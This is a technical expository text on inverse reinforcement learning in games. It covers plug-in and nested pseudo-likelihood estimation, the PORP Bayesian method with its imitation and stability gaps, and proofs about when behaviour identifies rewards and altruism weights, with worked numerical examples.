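Aguirregabiria and Mira (2007), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*, extended the plug-in approach to games. They traced its statistical form to Gong and Samaniego (1981), who replaced parameters of no direct interest with estimates and then maximised the likelihood over the rest. In a game, the parameters replaced with estimates are the other agents' policies.

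One of their examples is a group of supermarkets deciding each period whether to operate in a small city. A store's profit, before fixed and entry costs, is proportional to

(market size) / (2 + number of rivals)²

so a store with no rival earns 1/4 of some amount and a store with one rival earns 1/9 of it. If the data show that the only rival operates 60% of the time, the store can expect 0.4 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 1/9, or 1/6. The observer does the same averaging for the chances of each future state. Each store then faces what Aguirregabiria and Mira call "a game against nature", in which the rival's behaviour is a fixed feature of the environment, like the weather.

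In this model, the noise comes from each firm's private information about its costs. Under the usual assumption about how this information varies, an equilibrium is a QRE. Such a game can have several equilibria for the same profits and costs, but each firm has only one soft response to any given behaviour by its rivals. The pseudo-likelihood uses only this response, so it has one value for each candidate reward.

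Pseudo-likelihood also saves more computation with several agents than with one. Aguirregabiria and Mira point out that the computation needed to find an equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players. A quantal response method has to do this computation for every candidate reward. Some of this growth remains when the observer plugs in the others' observed play. In a game with four agents and five actions each, valuing one agent's action still means averaging over 125 combinations of the others' actions. But the observer does this before the search for the reward begins.

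Very large populations can be modelled as mean field games, in which each agent responds only to the proportion of the population in each state. The observer can then plug in those proportions instead of individual policies. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, then trained classifiers much as MA-AIRL does. They describe the resulting likelihood as "misspecified" because it treats the population's distribution as independent of the agents' policy, which in fact produces it.

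### The nested pseudo-likelihood loop

Plugging in raw frequencies wastes information. If the players are in equilibrium, the fitted rewards also provide information about their policies that can correct errors in the frequencies. Aguirregabiria and Mira add that raw frequencies can seriously bias the estimated rewards in small samples, and that sometimes the observer cannot estimate the frequencies reliably at all, for instance when markets differ in lasting ways that the data do not record.

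Their answer is the nested pseudo-likelihood algorithm, which they had published for single agents in 2002 and extended to games in 2007. It works as follows:

1. Estimate each agent's policy from the observed frequencies.
2. Hold all the policies fixed and calculate the discounted visits and entropy that follow from them.
3. Find the rewards that maximise the pseudo-likelihood, using those numbers.
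4. Replace each agent's policy with its soft response under the fitted rewards.
5. Return to step 2 with the new policies, and stop when they no longer change.

Stopping after step 3 gives the simple plug-in estimate. As Rawat and Rust explain, the loop swaps the order of the nested fixed-point algorithm by searching for rewards in the inner loop, where each trial takes little compute, and updating the policies only once per pass.

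As an example of the loop, suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma must share one altruism weight. Plugging in the raw frequencies of 45% and 30% gives a best shared weight of about 0.24. Under that weight, player 1's soft response is to cooperate 40% of the time and player 2's is 35%. Plugging in these rates and fitting again gives 38% and 37%. Each pass cuts the difference between the players to about 30% of what it was, and the loop ends with both at 37.5% and the weight still at about 0.24.

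If the loop stops, the policies are in equilibrium under the fitted rewards, because each one is the soft response to the others. In a game, however, this equilibrium may not be the best-fitting one. Step 3 ignores how a change in one agent's reward would alter the others' behaviour, while a full quantal response likelihood accounts for it.

The loop may also move away from the equilibrium the players are in, as Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler (2010) demonstrated in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games: A Comment*. In the prisoner's dilemma with β = 5 and λ = 3/7, it is an equilibrium for both players to cooperate half the time. If their observed cooperation rates are 52% and 48%, the next pass gives 54% and 46%, the one after gives 56% and 44%, and the gap keeps growing.

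Dearing and Blevins revised the loop to address such problems in *Efficient and Convergent Sequential Pseudo-Likelihood Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*. Their version updates the players' behaviour jointly instead of computing each player's response to the others separately, and it iterates on values instead of choice probabilities.

### One objective, different policies

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) showed how closely these methods resemble the ones that solve for behaviour under every candidate reward. It compared four methods for a single agent: the nested fixed-point algorithm, conditional choice probabilities, nested pseudo-likelihood and maximum causal entropy. Maximum causal entropy, a machine learning method that Ziebart introduced in 2010, chooses the most random policy that matches certain averages in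 the observed behaviour, such as how often a driver uses a motorway.

All four maximise the same objective, the sum of log π_R(a | s) over the observed choices, where

π_R(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q_R(s, a; π̃))

Here Q_R is the value of an action, including entropy, if the agent has reward R and follows the policy π̃ from the next step onwards. Sanghvi and colleagues set β to 1. The methods differ only in what they use for π̃.

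| Method | Policy π̃ used to value the future | Work for each change in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point; maximum causal entropy | The best soft policy under the candidate reward | Solve the whole decision problem again |
| Conditional choice probabilities | The observed frequencies | Update the values with fixed visit counts |
| Nested pseudo-likelihood | The observed frequencies, then the fitted policy from the previous pass | Update the values with fixed visit counts |

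Sanghvi and colleagues proved that the nested fixed-point algorithm and maximum causal entropy are the same method when the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

The gradient, which shows how to change the reward, also has a common form. For each observed choice, it is the effect of changing the reward on the value of the action taken, minus the average effect on the values of all the actions, weighted by their predicted probabilities. Methods that plug in a fixed π̃ calculate both parts from visit counts computed in advance. If π̃ is instead the best soft policy under the candidate reward, it changes at every step, so the observer must recalculate everything. The nested pseudo-likelihood loop recalculates the visit counts once per pass, but Sanghvi and colleagues note that it usually needs fewer than ten passes, while the search for the reward within each pass takes many times more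 steps.

The same formula explains the shared weight of 0.24 in the prisoner's dilemma. Raising λ raises the value of cooperating, relative to defecting, by 4 − q. Each player's contribution to the gradient is therefore

(4 − q) × (observed cooperation − predicted cooperation)

At the shared estimate, the model predicts cooperation rates of 39.8% for player 1 and 35.4% for player 2. Player 1 cooperates more than predicted and contributes 3.70 × 0.052, or 0.19. Player 2 cooperates less than predicted and contributes 3.55 × (−0.054), or −0.19. The two contributions cancel, so no small change in λ improves the fit.

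Sanghvi and colleagues' result covers a single agent, but the comparison extends to games, where the observer must specify the other agents' policies as well as the agent's own future policy. A quantal response method computes these policies from the equilibrium under the candidate reward, while a plug-in method estimates them from the data.

### When the two estimates agree

A quantal response method reaches the shared weight by a different route. With β = 1 and equal weights in this range, the game has a single QRE, in which both players cooperate at the same rate. If the observer saw each player equally often, the rate that fits best is the average of 45% and 30%, which is 37.5%. Solving

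ln(0.375/0.625) = 4λ − 1 − 0.375(1 + λ)

gives a λ of 0.238. The plug-in estimate, before any further passes of the loop, is 0.239.

The two estimates are close because the plug-in errors nearly cancel. The plug-in calculation uses a rate that is 7.5 points below the QRE rate for player 1's opponent and 7.5 points above it for player 2's. The gain from cooperating is linear in that rate, so one error raises the shared estimate by almost as much as the other lowers it.

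If each player can have its own weight, the two methods agree exactly. With weights of 0.30 and 0.17, cooperation rates of 45% and 30% are the QRE, so a quantal response method would choose the same weights. More generally, if the observed frequencies are an equilibrium under some candidate reward, and the solver finds that equilibrium, both methods fit the data as well as possible by choosing that reward.

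The methods give different estimates when no candidate reproduces the frequencies exactly, because each method trades off the errors differently. This happens, for example, when two players who behave differently must share one weight. *Asymptotic Least Squares Estimators for Dynamic Games* (Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler, 2008) shows that many estimators for dynamic games, including those of Hotz and Miller and of Aguirregabiria and Mira, differ only in how heavily they weight each equilibrium condition.

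The two methods can also give different estimates when a game has multiple equilibria, and plugging in the observed frequencies is sometimes more accurate. For example, in one of the unequal equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma with β = 5, one player cooperates 96.5% of the time and the other 3.5%. Plugging in each player's frequency gives the correct weight for both, about 0.43. A quantal response method would reject that weight if its solver returned the equilibrium in which both players cooperate 50% of the time.

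Plugging in observed frequencies fails if the observer pools groups in different equilibria. Suppose half the pairs in the matching game mostly meet at A and half mostly meet at B, so the pooled frequency of A is 50%. Against a partner who picks A half the time, A and B are equally good however much a player values matching, so the plug-in likelihood contains no information about that value. An observer who conditioned on the partner's actual action would at least see that the players tend to match.

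The estimates can also differ widely when the observer has seen much more of one player than of the other. Suppose both players have λ = 0.25 and β = 1. The observer sees player 1 cooperate in 76 of 200 choices and player 2 in four of only five. If the players share one weight, the QRE estimate is 0.26, because the equilibrium condition also uses player 1's 200 choices to infer player 2's cooperation rate. The plug-in estimate is 0.42, because it treats player 2's cooperation rate as known to be 80%, although five choices are compatible with a wide range of policies.

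## A Bayesian form of pseudo-likelihood: infer the policies first, then the rewards

Villin and Dimitrakakis propose the policy-oriented reward posterior (PORP) as an alternative to DRP. PORP allows for error in the observed frequencies by drawing many policies that could plausibly have produced the observed choices, scoring the candidate rewards against each policy and averaging the scores.

### Scoring a reward by what the agent gives up

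The idea comes from Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, who wanted to infer the goals of several agents, or of one agent across several tasks. They first set out a model in which the reward and a rationality parameter determine a softmax policy. They called such a choice "rather awkward and hard to justify" and offered a second model, which has a prior on how close to optimal the agent is. A policy is ε-optimal under a reward if, from every starting state, its earnings fall less than ε short of the best policy's. The observer has to specify how large a shortfall is plausible, but not what form the agent's mistakes take.

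The method draws policies from their posterior and computes each policy's shortfall under each candidate reward. For each ε, it spreads the probability over the rewards under which the policy is ε-optimal, then averages over ε and the policies.

Suppose a policy has shortfalls of 0, 1 and 3 under three candidate rewards, and the prior on ε is exponential with parameter c = 1. With probability 63%, ε is below 1 and only the first reward qualifies. With probability 32%, ε is between 1 and 3 and the first two rewards share the probability equally. With probability 5%, ε is above 3 and all three share it equally. The posterior probabilities of the three rewards are therefore 81%, 18% and 2%.

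Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf proved a bound on the error that comes from drawing only K policies. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, values can be as high as 20, and drawing 10,000 policies keeps the expected error in these values below about 0.7. The proof covers only a finite list of candidate rewards.

They also tried both models on a simulated task with five states in a chain. With long demonstrations, the second model consistently led to better policies than copying the agent did. The softmax model converged slowly because its sampler drew rewards from the prior, and few of those fitted a long record of behaviour. This result favours inferring the policies first, but it is not evidence against softmax.

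### The two steps

Villin and Dimitrakakis carried the method over to games. Step one infers the policies of each group separately, because an agent may act differently with different partners:

posterior(π) ∝ prior(π) × ∏ π(a | s)

The product runs over the group's observed choices. The formula doesn't include rewards, and the observer doesn't have to solve a game. The observer still has a lot to infer, because in the main test four agents form four groups of three, which makes 12 policies and 30,720 action probabilities, three times the number of intrinsic rewards.

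In the joint project from the previous section, continuing costs the agent 0.5 and gives its partner 1. If an observer with a flat prior has seen only ten decisions, eight of them to continue, about four in five of the sampled policies continue between 60% and 90% of the time. With β = 1, a rate of 60% implies an altruism weight of 0.08, and a rate of 90% implies 0.62. A plug-in estimate would give 0.44 and omit this spread.

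Step two scores the rewards:

posterior(R) ∝ prior(R) × ∏ average of exp(−c × gap(π̂; R, β))

The product runs over groups, and the average is over the sampled policies π̂ and the prior on β. The gap function is zero if π̂ is an equilibrium under R and β. The constant c sets how close to equilibrium the observer expects agents to be.

The exponential comes from the 2011 model. Under an exponential prior on ε, exp(−c × shortfall) is the probability that ε exceeds the shortfall. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also divided by the number of rewards that qualify at each ε, which favours the rewards that fit best. Without that division, the three rewards above would get 71%, 26% and 4%.

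### Two gap functions

The QRE imitation gap is the most that any one agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs:

max over i, max over π′ of ∑ [V_i(s; π′, π̂_−i) − V_i(s; π̂)]

The sum includes every state as a starting point, and the values include the bonus for randomness. Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted it from the Nash imitation gap, which has no such bonus. The bonus means that a reward of zero everywhere explains only random behaviour, instead of explaining all behaviour equally well.

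The policy stability gap compares each agent's policy with its soft response:

max over i of ∑ KL(π̂_i(· | s) ‖ σ_i(· | s)), where σ_i(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q_i(s, a; π̂))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ∑ π̂ ln(π̂/σ), which is zero only when the two distributions match. The values Q_i are calculated assuming that everyone, including agent i, follows π̂ from the next step onwards. Hotz and Miller's method calculates future value in the same way.

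Suppose the sampled policy continues the joint project 80% of the time. An altruism weight of 0.44 makes both gaps zero. To score a weight of 0, the observer first computes the sampled policy's value, which is 0.36. Continuing is then worth 0.18 less than quitting, so the soft response continues 46% of the time, and the stability gap is KL(80% ‖ 46%), or 0.25. For the imitation gap, the observer has to find the best policy for a selfish agent. That policy continues 56% of the time and is worth 0.82, so the gap is 0.82 − 0.36, or 0.46.

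The two gaps are closely related. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) gives an identity for a single agent, which also holds in a game if the other agents' policies are fixed. The value a policy loses relative to the best soft policy equals 1/β times its KL divergence from that policy, summed over the states it visits, with later visits discounted. In the project, the agent makes 3.57 discounted decisions and KL(80% ‖ 56%) is 0.129, and their product is again 0.46. Like the stability gap, the imitation gap therefore measures distance from a softmax policy. It uses the best policy under the candidate reward and weights each state by how often the agent reaches it, whereas the stability gap uses a one-step response and weights all states equally.

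A small stability gap also guarantees a small imitation gap. By an inequality in *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026), the value given up is at most 1/β times the divergence from the one-step response, summed over the states that the *best* policy would visit. For the project this bound is 0.50, just above the true 0.46. The guarantee weakens when β is small or the agents look far ahead, because both make the multiplier large.

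### What each gap costs to compute

| Method | Work for each candidate reward and β | Always one answer? |
|---|---|---|
| DRP | Find policies for all the agents that are soft responses to one another | No |
| PORP with the imitation gap | Find each agent's best policy against fixed partners | Yes |
| PORP with the stability gap | Value the sampled policies | Yes |

When its partners' policies are fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem with only one best soft policy. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that evaluating a given softmax policy also gives a single answer. Finding the best policy takes many rounds of updates for every candidate reward function. Evaluating a sampled policy takes much less work because the observer can reuse the same visit counts for every candidate, as in methods based on conditional choice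 probabilities.

Villin and Dimitrakakis found the imitation gap too demanding for their largest experiment, as they did DRP, and ran only the stability gap there.

Like the plug-in methods, PORP avoids the problem of choosing among equilibria. When the players in the matching game with β = 3 pick A 93% of the time, both of PORP's gaps are essentially zero under the matching reward and under the rival reward of 0.86 for picking A. The two explanations therefore tie, as they should.

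### Why this is a pseudo-likelihood

Villin and Dimitrakakis do not use the word "pseudo-likelihood", but the stability gap contains one. The divergence in each state splits into two parts:

KL(π̂ ‖ σ_R) = −H(π̂) − ∑ π̂(a | s) ln σ_R(a | s)

The entropy H(π̂) does not depend on the reward, so minimising the divergence over rewards is the same as maximising the second sum, the average log-probability that the soft response gives to the agent's actions. If π̂ is the observed frequencies, weighting this average by the number of visits to each state and summing gives the plug-in log-likelihood of the previous section. The stability gap therefore belongs in the row for conditional choice probabilities in Sanghvi and colleagues' scheme, which classifies methods by the policy they use to value the future. PORP replaces the single set of frequencies with a sample of policies.

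The imitation gap gives a similar result. It still plugs in the other agents' policies, but it recomputes the agent's own future behaviour for each candidate reward. It mixes the two families, since it solves a decision problem for each candidate without solving for an equilibrium.

This also means that, for one agent, exp(−c × gap) is the pseudo-likelihood of c observations in every state, relative to a perfect fit. An ordinary pseudo-likelihood uses the real number of observations, which grows as data come in, but the observer sets c by hand.

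The posterior's width depends heavily on c. In the prisoner's dilemma with β = 1, suppose both players have the same unknown λ and cooperate 38% of the time. With c = 15 and a flat prior, the posterior for λ has a standard deviation of about 0.15 once the policies are known well, and observing a million more choices would not narrow it. The posterior's centre may be accurate, but its width doesn't measure how much uncertainty about λ remains given the data. Setting c to the typical number of observations per state would be one way to bring the width closer to that uncertainty.

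### The worst-fitting agent

A pseudo-likelihood for a game multiplies the probabilities of all the agents' choices, so every agent's fit affects it. But both of PORP's gaps take a maximum over agents, so only the worst-fitting agent affects the score.

Suppose that in the same prisoner's dilemma, player 1's stability gap is 0.1 under some candidate. Player 2's altruism weight could then be anything from about 0 to 0.5 without changing the score, because player 2's gap stays below 0.1 throughout that range. The data may contain much more information about player 2, and summing the agents' gaps would use it.

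### Averaging weights or averaging gaps

The stability gap gives a state seen five times the same weight as one seen a thousand times. Whether that matters depends on how the observer averages over the sampled policies. PORP's formula and its algorithm differ on this, as DRP's do. The formula averages exp(−c × gap). The algorithm draws one policy and one β per group at each step of its Langevin walk and moves to reduce the gap, so over many steps it follows the average of the gap itself.

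Suppose an agent can help someone in two situations, and every candidate reward predicts the same rate of helping in both. The agent helps in 40% of 1,000 observations of the first situation and in 4 of 5 observations of the second. A pseudo-likelihood weighted by visits gives a best-fitting rate of 40%. PORP's formula, with c = 15 and a flat prior on policies, gives 48%, and the algorithm gives 56%.

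The formula does better than the algorithm because the sampled policies for the second situation vary widely, and the formula gives most of the weight to those that agree with the first situation. It counts a state with n observations as roughly c × n/(c + n) observations, which is 3.75 when n is 5 and c is 15, and is never more than c. The algorithm counts every state as c observations.

In states the observer has never seen, the sampled policies come entirely from the prior, which Villin and Dimitrakakis centre on random choice. If one action in such a state would lead somewhere valuable, the algorithm will tend to invent a reward for the other actions to offset that value and explain why the agent seems indifferent. Their prior on intrinsic rewards favours zero incentives where there is little information, which counteracts this tendency but may not cancel it.

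PORP's formula and algorithm also differ in how they treat the rationality parameter, β. The formula, unlike DRP's, applies one β to all of a group's behaviour, so in the earlier example of the selfish, careless agent its estimate of λ correctly settles near 0. The algorithm keeps drawing β from the prior, and its estimate settles at 0.44, the same as that of DRP's algorithm.

### The constant that PORP leaves out

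Strictly, the observer should divide each sampled policy's weights by a normalising constant Z(π̂), the total of prior(R) × exp(−c × gap) over all rewards, so that every sampled policy contributes equally to the posterior. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf could compute the equivalent sum because their list of rewards was finite. Villin and Dimitrakakis have thousands of continuous unknowns, so they assume Z is about the same for all sampled policies and drop it.

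Policies that many rewards can explain then get more weight. The result is still a proper posterior, but under a prior that makes such policies more probable.

For a single choice between two options, Z can be calculated exactly. With β = 1, c = 15 and a flat prior on the difference in value, Z is about 1.7 times as large for a policy that picks one option 90% of the time as for one that picks it 50% of the time. Near 50%, a small change in the difference in value changes behaviour a lot, so fewer differences fit the policy. If the observer has seen a thousand choices, the sampled policies are nearly identical and so are their values of Z, but after ten choices Z could vary enough between policies to matter.

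Villin and Dimitrakakis give a theoretical argument for each gap. For the imitation gap, they approximate Z from the gap's curvature around the best-fitting reward, and argue that this curvature is the same for every policy. With two options, however, the curvature is β × p(1 − p), which changes with the probability p of the first option, and this is why Z varies.

For the stability gap, they bound the ratio between the constants of two sampled policies. If every sampled policy is within a KL divergence of δ from the true one in each state, the ratio differs from 1 by an amount that shrinks in proportion to

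(number of states) × √δ × |ln δ|

The constants therefore become equal with unlimited data, though Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that this happens slowly. At realistic sample sizes, the bound is too loose to be useful. Their main test has about 100 observations per state for each group, so δ is roughly 0.02, and the bound allows the constants to differ by a factor of more than e^30,000.

A numerical check gives better support. They sampled 200 policies in random games of various sizes, after as few as three demonstrations of 100 steps, and estimated Z for each policy from 20,000 rewards. The estimates typically varied by no more than 20%, which would hardly matter because the weights of good and bad rewards can differ by factors of thousands. However, they drew the rewards from close to the true ones, so the check provides little evidence about rewards further away. Their printed formula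 for the estimate also contains exp(gap) where the method uses exp(−c × gap). If this is not just a misprint, they measured a different quantity.

### Does the method do without a model of behaviour?

Step one of PORP assumes only that the agents in a group keep to fixed policies and choose independently given the state. Step two relies on softmax choice, because both gaps are zero only at a QRE, where all policies are softmax. Villin and Dimitrakakis's claim that PORP, unlike DRP, "does not require such a behavioural assumption" as softmax choice is therefore true only of step one.

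An agent might choose among options worth 10, 6 and 0, picking the best one 80% of the time and mistakenly picking each of the others 10% of the time. Softmax choice never produces this pattern from these rewards, because it predicts more mistaken choices of the 6 than of the 0. The true rewards therefore have a stability gap of 0.08 even at the β that makes the gap smallest. A false set of rewards, in which the second and third options are worth the same, has a gap of zero at a suitable β. With c = 15, the false rewards get about three times the weight of the true ones, so the observer will tend to conclude that the agent cares little about the difference between the second and third options.

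A factor of three is mild, and a strong prior could overturn it. PORP is more flexible than DRP in that the observer controls how heavily it penalises departures from softmax. A lower c makes the method more tolerant of these departures but less able to distinguish between rewards, and the policy with the highest score is still a softmax one.

The 2011 shortfall doesn't use softmax, and in this example it is smaller under the true rewards than if the second and third options were both worth 0. Under the true rewards, the agent earns 8.6 on average, which is 1.4 below the best. Under the alternative, it would fall short by 2. But the shortfall is zero if all three options are worth 10, so only the prior can rule out an agent that doesn't care which option it gets. Adding the bonus for randomness removes this trivial explanation and reintroduces softmax.

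Villin and Dimitrakakis say it is unclear whether their gap functions capture human irrationality. Their experiments cannot settle this, because every demonstration came from a QRE, the one kind of behaviour for which the true rewards have a gap of zero.

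## Proofs about identification: which rewards and altruism weights behaviour can fix

More data makes an observer's estimates of the agents' policies more accurate, but even an observer who knew every policy exactly could not always tell which rewards produced them. Quantal response and pseudo-likelihood methods share this limit because both estimate rewards from behaviour alone.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

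Ng, Harada and Russell described the best-known ambiguity in 1999, in a paper on reward shaping, the practice of adding bonuses to a reward so that a program learns a task faster. Give each state s a number φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward to

r(s, a) + γ × (expected φ of the next state) − φ(s)

The agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses it one step later. Over any path, these gains and losses cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which no action can change. The best policy and the softmax policy therefore stay the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus changes the best policy in some environments.

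In the earlier joint project, an agent with β = 1 and γ = 0.9 continues 80% of the time. If the reward for quitting is 0, the reward for continuing must be about −0.06. Assigning a potential of 1 to the project and 0 to life after it changes the reward for continuing to −0.06 + 0.9 − 1, or −0.16, and the reward for quitting to −1. The agent still continues 80% of the time. Each period of the project gives the agent −0.5 and its partner 1, so the altruism weight is 0.44 under the first rewards and 0.34 under the second. The earlier estimate of 0.44 depended on the assumption that the reward for quitting is 0.

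The two sets of rewards give different predictions when circumstances change. Suppose the project starts to collapse half the time even when the agent continues. The agent would then continue 58% of the time under the first rewards and 72% under the second, so an observer who saw both situations could tell which rewards the agent has. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out when such variation determines a single agent's reward up to a constant in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

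### The scale of rewards

Behaviour cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards (see the first section). If all the agents share one β, this ambiguity does not affect the altruism weights, because doubling everyone's intrinsic rewards and halving β leaves every λ unchanged.

If each agent can have its own β, the altruism weights become ambiguous too. For example, if two agents each have λ = 0.5, we can double agent 2's intrinsic rewards, halve its β, raise its λ to 1 and lower agent 1's λ to 0.25 without changing either agent's behaviour. The weights depend on the relative units of the two agents' rewards, which a single pair's behaviour doesn't determine. Villin and Dimitrakakis fix these units by assuming that all agents have the same β.

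Observing more pairs also helps. If agent 1 meets agent 3 as well, doubling only agent 2's rewards would require agent 1 to halve its λ towards agent 2 but not towards agent 3. The model doesn't allow this, because each agent has the same λ towards everyone.

Even the sign of the rewards is ambiguous in principle. An agent with a negative β favours options with lower rewards, so reversing the signs of β and every reward leaves behaviour unchanged. Researchers remove this ambiguity by assuming that β is positive.

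### Preferences or mistakes?

Softmax choice is an assumption about how agents turn rewards into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without such an assumption. They described an agent as a reward plus a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. So if the planner could be anything, behaviour reveals nothing about the reward. A person who gives money away may be generous, or may want to keep the money but choose badly.

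An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this is not enough, because every policy has at least three very simple explanations:

- The agent is perfectly rational, and its only goal is to do exactly what it does.
- The agent is perfectly anti-rational, and its goal is to do anything else.
- The agent follows this policy whatever its reward is.

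They measured complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, all three are at most slightly more complex than the simplest possible explanation. An account with recognisable human goals and biases is probably more complex, so a preference for simplicity could easily lead the observer to a wrong account. They concluded that the observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which behaviour alone cannot supply.

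Kokotajlo replied in *Occam's Razor May Be Sufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2019) that similar reasoning would prevent physicists from separating the laws of nature from the initial conditions of the universe. The comparison is imperfect because a physicist who only wants to predict events can accept any split that gives the right predictions, while someone who wants to help an agent needs to know which part of its behaviour reflects its goals.

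Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) looked for weaker assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. One of their methods learns the planner from tasks in which the observer already knows the reward, then uses it to infer rewards in other tasks. It assumes that people make the same kinds of mistake in both sets of tasks. Similarly, the choice between 10 and 6 for oneself in the first section reveals β when the observer knows the payoffs.

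Data can also be evidence against a particular planner if the observer assumes that the planner stays the same across situations. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's main test, the agents' policies contain 24,576 independent log-odds, while the model has only 10,244 unknown rewards and altruism weights, so the model could not fit most sets of policies, whatever the rewards and weights. But if it does fit the policies, some other planner with different rewards would fit them equally well.

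### Where altruism affects behaviour

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that each agent's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and its own action. In a QRE, every agent's policy then satisfies

ln π_i(a | s)/β = r_i(s, a) + λ_i/(n−1) × ∑ r̄_k(s) + γ × (expected V_i of the next state) − V_i(s)

where the sum runs over the agent's partners and r̄_k(s) is partner k's average intrinsic reward in state s. This average does not depend on agent i's current action. In a one-shot game there is no next state, so the altruism term is the same for every action and cancels. A saint and a sadist with the same intrinsic rewards would behave identically. The model can reveal altruism only when an agent's action affects which state comes next, and its partners are better off in some states than in others.

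In the dictator game, by contrast, a standard experiment in which one person divides money and another receives it, one person's action pays the other directly. The same is true of the first section's choice between options A and B. A is worth 10 to the agent and B is worth 6 + 8λ, so λ affects even a single choice.

Villin and Dimitrakakis argue that their assumption isn't restrictive, because additional states can represent one agent's direct effects on another. Option B could lead to a state in which the other person receives the 8, but the payment then arrives one step later, so with γ = 0.9, B is worth 6 + 7.2λ. If the agent picks B 40% of the time with β = 1, the estimate of λ rises from 0.45 to 0.50. To correct this, the observer has to divide the other person's payment by γ.

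A simple example shows what an observer can learn from effects on future states. Each day, an agent decides whether to light a stove. Lighting it costs the agent 1 in effort and makes the house warm the next day. On a warm day, the agent gains w and its housemate gains 2. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the log-odds of lighting the stove are

−1 + 0.9 × (w + 2λ)

If the agent lights the stove on 48% of days, then w + 2λ is about 1. The agent might be indifferent to warmth and considerate (w = 0, λ = 0.5), enjoy warmth and be selfish (w = 1, λ = 0), or love warmth and be spiteful (w = 2, λ = −0.5). Observing more days with the same housemate will not distinguish between these possibilities. If the prior on λ is flat and the prior on w has a standard deviation of 0.4, the posterior for λ will have a standard deviation of at least 0.2 however long the observer watches.

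A new housemate who doesn't care about warmth would let us distinguish the three explanations. The agent would light the stove on 27% of days under the first explanation, 48% under the second and 69% under the third. A new housemate who also gained 2 from a warm day would not let us distinguish them.

The observer also needs to know how patient the agent is. If γ is 0.45, lighting the stove on 48% of days implies that w + 2λ is 2. An observer who underestimates how much the agent cares about the future will overestimate how much it values warmth or how altruistic it is.

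### One pair can fit almost any altruism weights

The stove example is not a special case. Suppose an observer sees one pair of agents and picks any combined rewards R_1 and R_2 that explain their policies. Write R̄_1 and R̄_2 for the average combined rewards in a given state, and choose any altruism weights whose product is not 1. The observer can then solve for the agents' average intrinsic rewards:

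r̄_1 = (R̄_1 − λ_1 × R̄_2)/(1 − λ_1λ_2)

The same formula with the labels swapped gives r̄_2. To find agent 1's intrinsic reward for each action, the observer subtracts λ_1 × r̄_2 from that action's combined reward. The resulting intrinsic rewards and altruism weights fit the policies perfectly.

One pair's behaviour is therefore consistent with almost any altruism weights. The same argument works for a single group of any size, apart from special combinations of weights. Villin and Dimitrakakis rule out some of these explanations by keeping intrinsic rewards between 0 and 1, but the observer assumes this bound rather than inferring it from behaviour.

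### What a second group adds

Villin and Dimitrakakis first assume that the observer knows the altruism weights and β. Their Proposition 1 states that one group's behaviour then fixes the intrinsic rewards up to shaping. Their formula is exact in general only for selfish agents. Shaping partner k's intrinsic reward changes k's average reward by an amount that depends on the next state expected under everyone's policies. Agent i's own action changes which state is likely to come next, so the terms in their proof don't fully cancel if i is altruistic. A correct version shapes the combined rewards and then solves for the intrinsic ones. This usually leaves the same amount of freedom, one number per state for each agent.

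A second group can remove this freedom by changing the agent's environment. In the joint project, replacing a reliable partner with one who walks out half the time has the same effect as making the project collapse half the time. A change to the agent's reward now goes undetected only if it leaves the agent's behaviour the same with both partners.

Villin and Dimitrakakis express this requirement as a rank condition. For each action a, let T_a be the matrix of next-state probabilities that agent i faces when its partners follow their policies. Stack the matrices I − γT_a for all the actions in one group, and put the corresponding stack for the other group beside it. With |S| states, the combined matrix has 2|S| columns. The condition is

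rank = 2|S| − 1

which means that the columns are as close to independent as they can be. One dependency always remains, because adding the same constant to a reward everywhere never changes behaviour. If the condition holds, no other potential can stay hidden in both groups.

The condition fails if the partners do not affect the next state or behave identically in the two groups. With more than one state, it also fails if agent i's own actions do not affect what happens next. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the condition is hard to check in practice, especially when β is unknown or the agents are not in equilibrium.

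For a selfish agent, the rank condition determines the intrinsic reward up to a constant. For an agent that cares about others, the observer must also identify the partners' rewards, since a change in those could offset a change in the agent's own. Villin and Dimitrakakis's Corollary 2 therefore requires every agent to appear in two groups that meet the rank condition.

Three groups are enough to show n + 1 agents at least twice each:

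- agents 1 to n
- agents 2 to n + 1
- everyone except agent 2.

With groups of two, these are the three possible pairs among three agents. Two groups would not be enough, because each group leaves out one agent, who would then appear in at most one group.

Corollary 2 has exceptions. If every agent has λ = −1, adding any number c(s) to everyone's intrinsic reward in state s does not change behaviour, because each agent gains c(s) itself and loses the same amount from its partners' gain. The observer therefore cannot detect the change, whichever groups it chooses.

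Full teams can cause a similar problem. In groups of three where every λ is 2, each agent acts on the group's total reward. Suppose the observer adds c(s) to the intrinsic rewards of agents 1, 2 and 4 and subtracts 2c(s) from agent 3's. Each of the three groups in the construction includes agent 3 and two of the others, so its total stays the same. Watching agents 1, 2 and 4 together would reveal the change.

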